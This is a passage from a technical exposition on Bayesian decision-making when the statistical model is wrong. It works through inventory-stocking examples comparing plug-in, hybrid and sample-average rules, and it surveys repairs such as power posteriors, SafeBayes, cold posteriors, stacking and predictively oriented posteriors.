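In the survey problem, the model is correctly specified because it allows every function $\theta$. The uniform prior on the cells also gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true success rates, but having the true rates in its support does not make the prior correct.

More data usually make up for a wrong prior when the number of parameters is fixed, but with infinitely many parameters, or more parameters than observations, the prior can matter at any sample size. Ritov and colleagues prove that if some estimate is uniformly consistent, then the Bayesian posterior also converges to the truth for a set of parameter values with prior probability one. But the values left out can include quite ordinary ones. In one example, their prior draws $k$ unknown quantities from a normal distribution with an unknown spread. They consider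 sets of values with noticeably thinner tails than a normal distribution, such as values spread evenly over an interval. The prior probability of such a set is 0.82 when $k=5$, 0.27 when $k=50$ and 0.0025 when $k=500$.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave an example of inconsistency in 1986. A fixed quantity is measured repeatedly, with errors from an unknown symmetric distribution. The quantity has a normal prior, and the error distribution has a standard prior with wide support. For some true error distributions, the posterior keeps swinging between two wrong values, however many measurements are taken.

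Freedman showed in 1965 that, in a certain topological sense, consistency is the exception among all pairs of priors and truths. *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013) maintains that Bayesians have still not adequately answered this theorem. However, being an exception in this sense does not mean having low probability, and Ritov and colleagues describe the sense as very weak. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior converges for independent observations if the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the true distribution, a stronger requirement than ordinary support. But her theorem concerns one fixed truth and unlimited data, so it offers little reassurance for a problem with 10,000 people and a million cells.

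Careful introspection is unlikely to produce a correct prior in such problems. Ritov compares two priors for a long list of parameters. Both draw each parameter from a normal distribution with variance 1, but the mean is 0 in the first and 0.002 in the second. Nobody could say which better matched their beliefs about a single parameter. Yet with four million parameters, the first prior gives a 98% probability that their average is below 0.001, while the second gives a 98% probability that it is above 0.001.

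## What happens when no parameter value is true?

More data cannot correct a misspecified model, in which no parameter value generates the data. The posterior usually still settles on one value, and the Bayesian rule picks the action that would be best if that value were true. The sample-average rule does not use the model, so its action keeps improving with more data. But it is noisier, and if the model is only slightly wrong, the Bayesian rule can continue to perform better for hundreds of observations.

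### What the posterior settles on

The posterior settles on the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that scored forecasts in the third section. With $g$ as the true density, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_\theta)=\int g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{p(y\mid\theta)}\,dy$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Bayes' formula multiplies the odds between two parameter values by the ratio of their likelihoods. With $n$ independent observations, the logarithm of that ratio is a sum of $n$ terms, each equal on average to the difference $d$ between the two values' divergences from the truth. The odds in favour of the closer value therefore grow roughly like $e^{nd}$, while the prior contributes only a fixed factor. Jewson credits the general result to several papers, including Berk (1966) and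 Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012).

Suppose a shop assumes that its weekly demand, in hundreds of items, is normally distributed with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. Demand is in fact normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the true mean is $\mu$ and the model's mean is $m$, the divergence is

$$0.81+\tfrac12(m-\mu)^2$$

This is smallest at $m=\mu$, so the posterior concentrates on the right mean. After 1,000 weeks, the odds favouring $\mu$ over a value 0.2 away are typically about 500 million to one. But the 0.81 term remains however much data arrive. Because it is the same for every value of $m$, it cancels out of the odds, and the posterior doesn't show that anything is wrong. The shop could discover the problem by adding a rival model to the comparison. After ten weeks, the odds would typically favour a standard deviation of 2 over a standard deviation of 1 by about 3,000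 to one.

The posterior's spread is also wrong. With a correct model and a large sample, the spread of the posterior matches the sampling error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, so a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of samples. With a misspecified model, Jewson reports, the posterior is still approximately normal in large samples, but its variance no longer matches that error:

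$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{H^{-1}}{n},\qquad\text{actual variance of the estimate}\approx\frac{H^{-1}JH^{-1}}{n}$$

Here $H$ is minus the average curvature of one observation's log-likelihood, and $J$ is the variance of its slope. The two are equal if the model is correct. In the shop's case $H=1$ and $J=4$, so the posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$ while the typical error is $2/\sqrt n$. With a flat prior, a 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean in only 67% of samples, whatever their size. Jewson cites a 2013 paper by Müller, among others, on this failure.

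### Stocking for 95% of weeks

Now suppose the shop loses 1 dollar for each leftover item and 19 dollars for each item it is short. The best order is then the 95th percentile of demand, which is $1.645\times2=3.29$ above the true mean.

With a flat prior, the Bayesian shop orders $1.645\sqrt{1+1/n}$ above the sample mean. The gap between next week's demand and the sample mean has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{1+1/n}$. The square roots cancel, so the order covers demand with probability 79.5% at every sample size.

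The sample-average shop orders the 95th percentile of past demand, which approaches the correct order of 3.29 above the mean as data accumulate. With fewer than 20 weeks of data, it orders the largest demand on record. The table gives the average weekly cost in dollars.

| Weeks of data | Bayesian, assumes 1 | Sample-average | Bayesian, assumes 2 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 701 | 740 | 461 |
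| 5 | 686 | 650 | 452 |
| 10 | 657 | 499 | 433 |
| 19 | 643 | 461 | 423 |
| Unlimited | 627 | 413 | 413 |

The sample-average rule overtakes the misspecified Bayesian rule after only five weeks. With unlimited data, the misspecified shop pays about 50% more than necessary, and it expects to pay only 206 dollars a week, about a third of its actual cost. With only four weeks of records, a shop with a correct model (last column) pays 279 dollars a week less than one using the sample-average rule.

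Averaging over the posterior helps a little here. With four weeks of data, the Bayesian shop pays 701 dollars and a plug-in shop with the same wrong standard deviation pays 766, because the Bayesian shop adds a margin for uncertainty about the mean. The margin helps because the assumed spread is too small. If the assumed spread were too large, the margin would increase an order that was already excessive. In either case, the margin disappears as data accumulate, and both shops end up paying the same.

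Correcting the spread of the posterior would not correct the order quantity either, because with plenty of data the posterior for the mean is already very narrow, and the safety stock depends on the assumed standard deviation of demand.

### When the shape is wrong

If demand is normal, the shop could solve the problem by estimating the standard deviation as well as the mean, because the model would then contain the true distribution. But real demand may not be normal.

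The normal distribution closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence has the true mean and standard deviation, and a few extreme values can inflate that standard deviation. Suppose demand has the same mean every week, but a standard deviation of 1 in 99% of weeks and 10 in the other 1%. The closest normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the shop ends up ordering 2.32 above the mean. That is 38% more safety stock than the 1.68 needed to cover 95% of weeks.

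Jewson attributes this sensitivity to the logarithm in the divergence, which makes the penalty grow without limit as the model's density at an observation approaches zero. An observation that is nearly impossible under the model can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones, so slightly changing the model's tails or removing one outlier can change the conclusions a lot.

A wrong model can also be harmless, because the effect of misspecification depends on the decision as well as on how far the model is from the truth. In the earlier example, the shop assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the truth is 2. If leftovers and shortages instead cost the same, the best order is the median, which for a normal distribution is also the mean. The Bayesian shop orders the sample mean, so its wrong standard deviation doesn't affect the order. The sample-average shop orders the sample median, which is noisier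 than the mean, as explained in the second section. The misspecified Bayesian rule therefore does better however much data arrive.

### Fitting the model to the data or to the decision

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the plug-in rule, using the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the sample-average rule and the hybrid from the first section. The hybrid picks the parameter value whose recommended action would have done best on the past data.

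The hybrid rule can pick a parameter value that describes the data badly. In the shop example, where the model's standard deviation is wrong, it chooses the mean $m$ for which $m+1.645$ equals the 95th percentile of past demand. This estimate of the mean is 1.645 too high, which exactly makes up for the missing safety stock. With one product and one parameter, the hybrid rule therefore places the same order as the sample-average rule.

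If the model is correctly specified, all three rules converge to the best action, and their regrets shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore multiplied regret by $n$ and compared the resulting distributions in large samples. They proved that the plug-in rule does best, the hybrid rule second best and the sample-average rule worst, with ties possible. This ranking holds both for average regret and for the probability that regret exceeds any given threshold.

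Regret is roughly proportional to the squared error in the action, as in the third section. Under the usual smoothness conditions, no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples than the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the plug-in rule beats the hybrid. The hybrid beats the sample-average rule because it considers only actions that are best for some parameter value, and these include the best action if the model is correct.

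If the model is misspecified, the sample-average rule's regret still tends to zero, but the other two rules can be left with some regret however much data they have. In the limit, the hybrid's regret is never larger than the plug-in rule's, because the hybrid finds the best action that the model can recommend. Elmachtoub and colleagues describe this as a complete reversal of the ranking, but the theorem allows ties, including cases like the median order, where the plug-in rule's regret also tends to zero. The comparison then depends on how large the regrets are as they approach zero, and the plug-in rule may still do better.

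One test of the theory used a shop with five products. Demand for product $j$ was normal with a mean of $3j$ and a standard deviation of 1. Shortages cost 5 per item and leftovers cost 1. The analyst knew that the means were proportional to $j$ but had to estimate the factor. In the wrong model, the assumed standard deviations for the five products were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The ranking matched the theory at every sample size tested, from 10 to 50 observations, with 50 simulated data sets at each size. The plug-in rule did best with the correct model and worst with the wrong one. The ranking was the same when total stock was limited and in a portfolio problem where the wrong model reversed the order of the assets' standard deviations. In another 500 simulations with two products and a correct model, the plug-in rule also had the lowest average regret and the fewest large regrets.

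The theorems also make it possible to calculate how large the differences are in the five-product shop. The lowest possible cost is about 7.5.

| Average regret | Correct model, 50 observations | Wrong model, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.015 | 7.6 |
| Hybrid | 0.033 | 6.8 |
| Sample-average | 0.17 | 0 |

The correct model saves about 2% of the total cost compared with the sample-average rule, whereas the wrong model roughly doubles the cost. The hybrid rule recovers little of that loss because it can adjust only one number to correct five orders.

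### Why the result carries over to the Bayesian rule

None of the three rules averages over a posterior, but in large samples the plug-in results also apply to the Bayesian rule. In smooth models with a fixed number of parameters and a prior that does not exclude the relevant value, the Bayesian and plug-in actions differ by order $1/n$. With a correct model, both typically differ from the best action by order $1/\sqrt n$. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of this error, so averaging changes regret only by order $1/n^{3/2}$, which is too small to affect a comparison of differences of order $1/n$.

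The convergence result in the third section implies that the two rules also end up with the same action, and therefore the same regret, when the model is misspecified.

This argument does not cover small samples. In the fourth section's example of a shop with exponential demand and four past seasons of data, the prior could make the Bayesian rule better or worse than the plug-in rule. Elmachtoub and colleagues also caution that when data are scarce, a correct model with many parameters can have so much variance that a small, wrong model does better.

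The sample-average rule also has a practical weakness. Suppose the shop knows the weather forecast and the date before it orders, and no two weeks match on both. In hindsight, the best order for each past week was that week's demand. A rule that reproduces these orders fits the past perfectly but gives no guidance for a new combination of forecast and date. The shop has to restrict how the order may depend on the forecast and the date, and that restriction can be wrong too.

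### How wrong is too wrong?

The 2023 theorems treat a tiny error in the model the same as a large one. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that the ranking of the plug-in and hybrid rules therefore changes abruptly once the model is at all wrong. They replaced the separate cases for correct and incorrect models with bounds that depend on the sample size and the amount of misspecification.

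They found that the hybrid rule has a "universal double benefit". Its regret with unlimited data is no larger than the plug-in rule's, and its regret usually approaches that limit faster as data accumulate. The gap shrinks like $1/n$ for the hybrid rule, but can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$ for the plug-in rule.

In the single-product shop, the wrong standard deviation makes the plug-in order settle where the cost is still falling by about 3 dollars for each extra item, so small errors in the sample mean change the cost noticeably. With 100 weeks of data, the plug-in shop's expected weekly cost averages about 632 dollars, with a standard deviation of about 62 dollars across data sets. The hybrid order settles at the bottom of the cost curve, where small errors hardly matter, so the hybrid shop pays only about 9 dollars more than the minimum of 413. Most of the difference in average cost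 comes from the plug-in order being too small, since the extra variation can lower the cost as well as raise it.

When the model is nearly correct, the plug-in rule can have a small advantage over the hybrid rule because it is less likely to produce very large regrets. For moderate regrets, there is generally no fixed ranking.

Lan and colleagues studied the same question by letting the misspecification shrink as the sample grows. If its size is $1/n^\alpha$, there are three cases:

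- If $\alpha$ is above ½, the misspecification is small compared with the sampling error, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The ranking is the same as for a correct model, with the plug-in rule first.
- If $\alpha$ is below ½, the misspecification is large compared with the sampling error, and the sample-average rule comes first.
- If $\alpha$ is exactly ½, the two are of similar size and any of the three rules can win.

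The shrinking error is an assumption used to study situations where misspecification and sampling error are similar in size, not a claim that more data improves a real model. In practice, a model's error stays the same while the sampling error falls, so a model can start in the first case and end in the second.

In simulations of the stocking problem, Lan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2, 0.5 and 0.1, which with 100 observations gives misspecification of size 0.0001, 0.1 and 0.63. The plug-in rule had the lowest regret when the misspecification was smallest, and the sample-average rule had the lowest when it was largest. At the middle size, the hybrid rule had the lowest regret for both kinds of misspecification they tried, though their theorem does not guarantee this.

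In the five-product shop, the ranking also reversed gradually as Elmachtoub and colleagues moved the assumed standard deviations from their correct value of 1 towards 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With 50 observations, the large-sample formulas imply that the plug-in rule has the lowest average regret until the first product's assumed standard deviation reaches about 1.24. The hybrid rule is best from there to about 1.37, and the sample-average rule is best beyond that. An error of less than 40% in one product's standard deviation, with smaller errors for three others, is therefore enough to cancel the advantage of using a model.

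### Misspecification that the fit absorbs

The kind of misspecification matters as well as the amount. Lan and colleagues prove that an error in the model has almost no effect on the plug-in rule's action when it changes the distribution in nearly the same way as a small change in one of the parameters would. The estimate then shifts to absorb the error.

In their example, the model is a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The true density is proportional to

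$$(1+tz)\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

wherever $1+tz$ is positive, and zero elsewhere. This distribution is not normal for any positive $t$. But for small $t$ it is very close to a normal distribution with a mean of $t$, and that is the distribution the model settles on.

With $t=0.1$, the true 95th percentile is 1.737 and the fitted model's is 1.745. An order based on the model covers demand 95.1% of the time. The sample quantile would need tens of thousands of observations to do better, by the rough formula in the next part. This result holds for any decision that meets their smoothness conditions, not only stocking, because it depends only on the model and the direction of the error.

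### A crossover for the 95th percentile

For decisions that involve a single number, such as one order, the results of Lan and colleagues reduce to a simple approximation. Let $v/n$ be the variance of a rule's action and $b$ its bias, meaning how far the action would still be from the best one with unlimited data. If $\ell''$ is the curvature of the expected loss at its minimum, then

$$\text{average regret}\approx\tfrac12\,\ell''\Big(\frac{v}{n}+b^2\Big)$$

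The sample-average rule has no bias but the largest $v$. The plug-in rule has the smallest $v$, and with a wrong model it can have the largest bias. The sample-average rule overtakes it at

$$n=\frac{v_{\text{sample}}-v_{\text{model}}}{b^2}$$

Suppose the shop needs the 95th percentile of demand and fits a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. Its estimate is the sample mean plus 1.645 times the sample standard deviation. Measured in units of the true standard deviation, and with demand close to normal, the two variances are

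$$v_{\text{model}}=1+\frac{1.645^2}{2}=2.353,\qquad v_{\text{sample}}=\frac{0.95\times0.05}{0.1031^2}=4.465$$

where 0.1031 is the height of the standard normal density at 1.645. The sample quantile is so much noisier because it depends mainly on the few observations near the top of the sample, whereas the model uses all of them.

The difference is 2.112. If the model's bias is 0.1 standard deviations, the sample quantile becomes better after about 211 observations. If the bias is 0.05, it takes about 845, because halving the bias quadruples the data needed. The same figures apply approximately to a Bayesian with a smooth prior, since averaging hardly changes the order at these sample sizes.

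These errors are small in practice. An order that is 0.1 standard deviations too low covers 93.9% of weeks instead of 95%, and one that is 0.05 too low covers 94.5%.

A shop that only counted its shortages could not tell that the simpler rule had become better. Over 211 weeks, a correct 95% order would fall short about 10.6 times on average and the biased order about 12.9 times, but the count varies by about 3 either way through chance alone. A test that used the whole shape of the demand distribution might reveal the problem sooner.

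If the bias is the same, the crossover comes later for more extreme percentiles. At the 99th percentile, the sample quantile needs about 1,020 observations to beat a fitted normal distribution with a bias of 0.1, because so few observations are that large. But the bias is often larger at extreme percentiles. Suppose demand follows a Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution but has fatter tails. With unlimited data, the fitted normal distribution puts the 95th percentile only 0.02 standard deviations too high, but it puts the 99th percentile 0.15 too low.

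## Can the posterior be repaired for a wrong model?

Statisticians have proposed several repairs, each of which fixes some consequences of a wrong model but not others. The sample-average rule in the previous section avoids the problem by not using a model. The repairs keep a model, or at least a prior, but change how the data update the prior or how the analyst combines forecasts. Each has a drawback when the model is right.

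### Raising the likelihood to a power

The power posteriors mentioned in the third section raise the likelihood to some power $\eta$:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,\pi(\theta)$$

Raising the likelihood to a power of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and raising it to 0 gives the prior. With a power of one half, 100 observations count about as much as 50 normally would. According to Jewson, most work has used powers below 1 to guard against overconfidence.

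The shop in the previous section assumed a standard deviation of 1 (in hundreds of items) when the true value was 2, so its posterior for mean demand was too narrow. With a flat prior, a power of one quarter raises the posterior variance from $1/n$ to the correct $4/n$, and 95% intervals then contain the true mean in 95% of samples instead of 67%. In this example, the right power is the assumed variance divided by the true one. It would be 4 if the shop had assumed a standard deviation of 2 and the true value were 1. Jewson points out that with several parameters, a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty about all of them.

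The shop's order hardly changes, though. With a power of one quarter, the forecast for next week has a variance of $1+4/n$. After 100 weeks of data, the shop orders 1.68 above the sample mean instead of 1.65, but it needs to order about 3.31 above. To get the order right, the shop would have to use a power of $1/(3n+4)$, which is 1/304 after 100 weeks and keeps falling as more data arrive.

This agrees with the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues discussed in the third section, which implies that the power hardly affects forecasts once the posterior is narrow. They also warn against choosing the power by cross-validation, which predicts each observation from the others. In their small simulated samples, it mostly selected a power of either zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which gives the plug-in forecast.

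They mention a further repair by Wu and Martin, who also raise the model's forecast density to the same power. In the shop example, raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power of one quarter and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 4. This is exactly the forecast the correct model would have given. The repair works so well here because only the model's spread is wrong.

If the model is right, a power of one quarter makes the intervals twice as wide as they need to be. It also makes forecasts worse, raising their average Kullback–Leibler loss, the measure used for Aitchison's result, by 28% with 10 observations and by 4% with 100.

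### When averaging overfits

A power below 1 can greatly improve predictions when the posterior has not yet settled. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) gives an example. An analyst predicts an outcome by averaging over 51 linear regressions, the first with no variables, the second with one, and so on up to 50. All assume the noise has the same variance everywhere.

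That assumption is the only mistake. Each observation has a 50% chance of having all its variables and its outcome exactly zero. Otherwise, the variables are random, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus noise with variance 1/20. The regression with those four variables therefore contains the true coefficients.

The ordinary posterior nevertheless favoured regressions with far too many variables, and its predictions were poor. It recovered only in much larger samples, and needed more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the noise did have constant variance, adding useless variables did no harm.

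Although the points at zero lie exactly on the true regression line, they favor overfitting. A regression with many variables can fit a small sample closely, so its estimated noise variance is small. Its forecast for a new point also includes the uncertainty about the coefficients, which widens the forecast only when the variables are not zero. Averaged over the posterior, its forecasts are therefore narrow at zero and wider elsewhere, as they should be, a pattern that no single distribution in the model can produce.

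Bayes' formula scores each regression by the log probability that its averaged forecasts gave to the data, so it gives more weight to regressions that can imitate the changing variance. In one run, after about 90 observations, the averaged forecasts had beaten the best single distribution by a margin that would have had probability below $e^{-30}$ if the model and prior had been right. The forecasts had about the right width, but squared error depends on the centre, which was wrong.

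Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, learns the power from the data:

1. Choose a grid of powers. They used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the observations in order. Before each one, calculate the power posterior from the observations so far.
3. Work out the expected log loss of predicting the next observation with a single parameter value drawn at random from that posterior.
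4. Add up these losses and choose the power with the smallest total.

The third step is the important one. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing such a setting use the first of these two losses, while SafeBayes uses the second:

$$-\log\int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,p_\eta(\theta\mid D_{<i})\,d\theta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int-\log p(y_i\mid\theta)\,p_\eta(\theta\mid D_{<i})\,d\theta$$

Here $D_{<i}$ is the data before observation $i$. The first loss can be small because bad parameter values can combine into a good forecast, but the second is small only if most of the values forecast well on their own.

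In a polynomial version of the experiment, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 after 100 observations and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations as when the model was correct. Even a good method should need this many, because half the observations carry almost no information.

When the model was right, SafeBayes did slightly worse than the ordinary posterior. It also requires much more computation, since 100 observations and 25 powers require computing 2,500 posteriors.

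If the analyst uses only the regression with all 50 variables, raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ has the same effect on the estimated coefficients as multiplying their prior variance by $\eta$. A Bayesian with a tighter prior would therefore make the same predictions. But when Grünwald and van Ommen used empirical Bayes to choose the prior variance, it shrank the coefficients far too little under the wrong model, although it performed best under the correct one.

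Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be "evil", and the effect was smaller in milder versions. With a finite number of variables, the ordinary posterior eventually recovers. Their simulations suggest that it might never recover with infinitely many, but Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this. They also cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes did much better than the ordinary posterior on several real data sets.

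### A proof for classifiers

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) proves that the failure can be permanent in a related problem. An analyst has an infinite list of classifiers, which are rules that predict a yes-or-no label. Bayes' formula needs probabilities, so the analyst assumes that each classifier has an unknown error rate that is the same for every kind of case. This assumption is common in machine learning, but it is false in the paper's example because some cases are harder than others.

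Suppose the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time. Grünwald and Langford show that the Bayesian classifier, which averages over the posterior, can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 25.9%, no matter how much data there is. Choosing the single most probable classifier can be worse, with an error rate close to 36.1%. A method that minimises an upper bound on the error rate, calculated from each classifier's past errors and prior probability, does converge to the best classifier.

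This can happen even if the analyst's prior over classifiers is exactly right, in the sense that the best classifier is drawn from that distribution. The analyst still has to add an assumption about errors to turn it into a prior over probability distributions, and that assumption is wrong.

### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Research on neural networks found the opposite pattern. A neural network is a flexible model with thousands or millions of parameters, called weights. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that the ordinary posterior over these weights predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way, which is a plug-in rule. Predictions improved when they raised the posterior to a power above 1. Physicists describe such a distribution as having a low temperature, so the improvement became known as the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues raised the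 prior to the same power as the likelihood, which for a normal prior is the same as reducing its variance.

Researchers have since tested three main explanations.

**Curated labels.** Laurence Aitchison pointed out in 2021 that the creators of image collections often keep a picture only if several people agree on its label. Suppose each person independently labels a blurry picture "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1. If three people agree, the label is "cat" with probability $0.9^3/(0.9^3+0.1^3)$, or 99.9%. The probability of the data therefore involves the usual likelihood raised to the third power, and a power above 1 corrects a model whose noise level is too high.

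Programmers often use data augmentation, which means training a network on altered copies of each picture, such as mirror images. This makes it unclear how many observations each picture should count for. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior with a more accurate method that takes a great deal of computation, and found that cold posteriors brought little or no benefit without augmentation.

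Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the usual normal prior on the weights contributed to the effect. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues later tried priors that more closely matched the weights of trained networks. These priors reduced the effect in simple networks but slightly increased it in a more complex type used for images.

Lorenzo Noci and colleagues tested all three explanations in 2021. They produced the effect by artificially curating the labels, by augmenting the data and by using a bad prior, but did not find it in a real curated data set. Augmentation was enough to cause the effect but was not required. They concluded that the effect probably has no single cause and therefore no simple fix.

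More recent work looks for the best power for each problem. In 2025, Kenyon Ng and colleagues proposed estimating it from the data and noted that a colder posterior is not always better. The theorem of McLatchie and colleagues does not settle the question either because, as they point out, neural networks never meet its assumptions.

The shop example shows that a power above 1 suits a model that overstates the noise, and a power below 1 suits one that understates it. But a high power makes the posterior overconfident when the model is correct. In the shop example, a power of 4 would halve the width of the intervals for the mean, so 95% intervals would contain the true mean in only 67% of samples.

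### Averaging models and stacking them

Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of model as one more unknown parameter. Its forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by each model's posterior probability. As with the posterior in the previous section, if all the models are wrong, the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence usually ends up with all the weight, even if a mixture would forecast much better.

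Suppose 60% of a shop's weeks are quiet and 40% are busy, and the shop cannot tell in advance which kind is coming. Demand, measured from a baseline, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in quiet weeks and 3 in busy weeks. The shop has two models, one that treats every week as quiet and one that treats every week as busy.

A week with demand $y$ adds $4.5-3y$ to the log odds in favour of the quiet model. Average demand is 1.2, so the log odds rise by 0.9 a week on average. After 200 weeks, the quiet model has nearly all the weight in about 99% of samples. A shop that wanted to cover demand in 95% of weeks would then order 1.645, which is enough in only about 60% of weeks.

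Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have given the best combined forecasts:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sum_{k}w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid D_{-i})$$

The weights $w_k$ are nonnegative and add up to one. $D_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$, so each model is scored on an outcome that was not used to fit it. In the example, the weights approach 0.6 and 0.4 because that mixture is the true distribution. The order approaches 4.15, which covers 95% of weeks.

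The difference is just as clear when neither model is closer to the truth. If half the weeks are quiet and half are busy, the log odds have no trend, but their standard deviation after 100 weeks is about 54. In about 93% of samples, model averaging gives more than 99% of the weight to one model, and which one is a matter of chance. The analyst would seem to have overwhelming evidence for a model that is no better than the other.

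Yuling Yao and colleagues gave a similar example in 2018. The true distribution is normal with a mean of 3.4, and the candidates are eight normal distributions with means of 1 to 8. Model averaging converges on the candidate with a mean of 3, whereas stacking mixes the candidates with means of 3 and 4.

In 2003, Bertrand Clarke compared model averaging and stacking in a series of computed examples. When the true model was on the list, model averaging was never worse than stacking and was often better, as long as the noise was not too large relative to the effects. When the true model was missing, stacking usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin, but model averaging could still do better if the listed models could approximate what was missing.

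So stacking has a disadvantage when one of the models is right. In the shop example, if every week were quiet, the odds against the busy model would grow roughly like $e^{4.5n}$. Stacking estimates its weights from the same data, so it can give the busy model some weight by chance.

Stacking is also sensitive to extreme values because it uses the log score. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (Choi, Spencer and Dey, 2026) gives an example in which 80% of observations come from a standard normal distribution and 20% from one with ten times the standard deviation. The log score can rank a fat-tailed model centred on 3 above the standard normal model, although most of the data lie around zero. The paper proposes replacing the logarithm with a score that limits the influence of any one observation.

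### Posteriors that aim at good predictions

Stacking combines a short list of models. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply a similar idea to all the parameter values within one model. They start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ over parameter values that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int\log p(y_i\mid\theta)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)}{n}$$

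The first term is the average log loss of the individual parameter values, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. As data accumulate, the penalty fades, and the best way to keep the first term small is to put all the probability on the single best value. The predictively oriented posterior moves the logarithm outside the integral:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)}{n}$$

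The first term is now the loss of the combined forecast, so parameter values that forecast badly alone can stay in the mixture if they improve that forecast together. SafeBayes is designed not to reward such combinations, because its purpose is to find the best single parameter value.

The repair is exact for the shop that understates its standard deviation. The shop models demand as normal with mean $m$ and variance 1. If $m$ varies normally around the true mean $\mu$ with variance 3, the combined forecast is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $1+3=4$, which is the true distribution. The repaired posterior therefore converges to a spread of values for $m$ instead of a single one. With unlimited data, the shop places the correct order and pays about a third less than under the ordinary posterior.

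McLatchie and colleagues prove that this works more generally. If some mixture of the model's distributions equals the truth, the forecast converges to the truth. If no mixture does, but some mixture is closer than any single distribution, the forecast approaches the best mixture and beats the ordinary posterior in large enough samples. The proof assumes independent observations and allows scores other than the logarithm. For bounded scores, and for the logarithm under extra conditions, the gap to the best mixture shrinks at least as fast as about $\log n/\sqrt n$.

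However, mixing can only widen a forecast. If the shop assumed a standard deviation of 2 and the true value were 1, every mixture would have a variance of at least 4. The new posterior would then settle on a single value of $m$, as the ordinary one does, and the shop would keep ordering too much.

The spread of the new posterior for $m$ describes a mean that seems to differ from week to week, not uncertainty about the long-run average. With 1,000 weeks of data, the sample mean estimates average demand to within about 0.12, but the posterior still stretches about 3.4 either side of its centre. The shop has to account for this when it forecasts total demand over a year. Drawing a new $m$ for each of the 52 weeks gives the total the correct standard deviation of 14.4, while drawing one $m$ and keeping it all year gives about 90.

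McLatchie and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real data. In one simulation, 1,000 points lay in a square. The label was certain in two opposite corners, and both labels were equally likely in the other two. No single logistic regression can describe this pattern, but a mixture of them can. The ordinary posterior concentrated on one boundary between the labels and gave overconfident predictions in the corners where the label was random, while the new posterior's predictions were close to the true probabilities.

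They also predicted the redshift (a measure of distance) of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars with a 21-parameter regression. The ordinary posterior's prediction intervals were too narrow at levels above 90%, because the data had a long tail that the model could not describe. The new posterior's intervals were much closer to their stated coverage. In data on 5,988 golf putts, the new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. These may reflect two groups of golfers, but the data do not identify such groups directly.

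When the model is right, the theorem guarantees only that the method's extra loss is at most of order $\log n/\sqrt n$, which is weak when the ordinary posterior's loss falls like $1/n$. A rough calculation for a normal mean, with a wide prior and with $Q$ restricted to normal distributions, gives an average loss of about $1/n$, compared with $1/(2n)$ for the ordinary posterior. The forecast is then about as good as the ordinary one would be with half the data. The version of the method in the theorem also gives the data less weight relative to the prior than the formula above does, and its loss in the same calculation falls only like $1/\sqrt n$.

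The posterior is also hard to compute. There is no simple way to update it when a new observation arrives, and the analyst has to simulate many interacting parameter values at once. McLatchie and colleagues say that simple versions of their algorithm are not feasible for models with many parameters.

Other methods start with a forecasting model for future data and derive the uncertainty about a parameter from it. These methods don't protect against a wrong model either. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) shows that if the forecasting model is wrong, the methods' intervals can miss the parameter's true value almost every time.

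### Replacing the likelihood with a loss or a utility

Another approach is to drop the log-likelihood and update the prior with some other measure of how well a parameter value has done:

$$p_\lambda(\theta\mid D)\propto\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda\,\ell(D,\theta)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the data and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the data get. Jewson describes several losses that reduce the influence of outliers, including the $\beta$-divergence loss, which Choi and colleagues also use. This loss weights observations almost as the likelihood does when $\beta$ is close to 1, and gives less weight to unlikely ones as $\beta$ rises.

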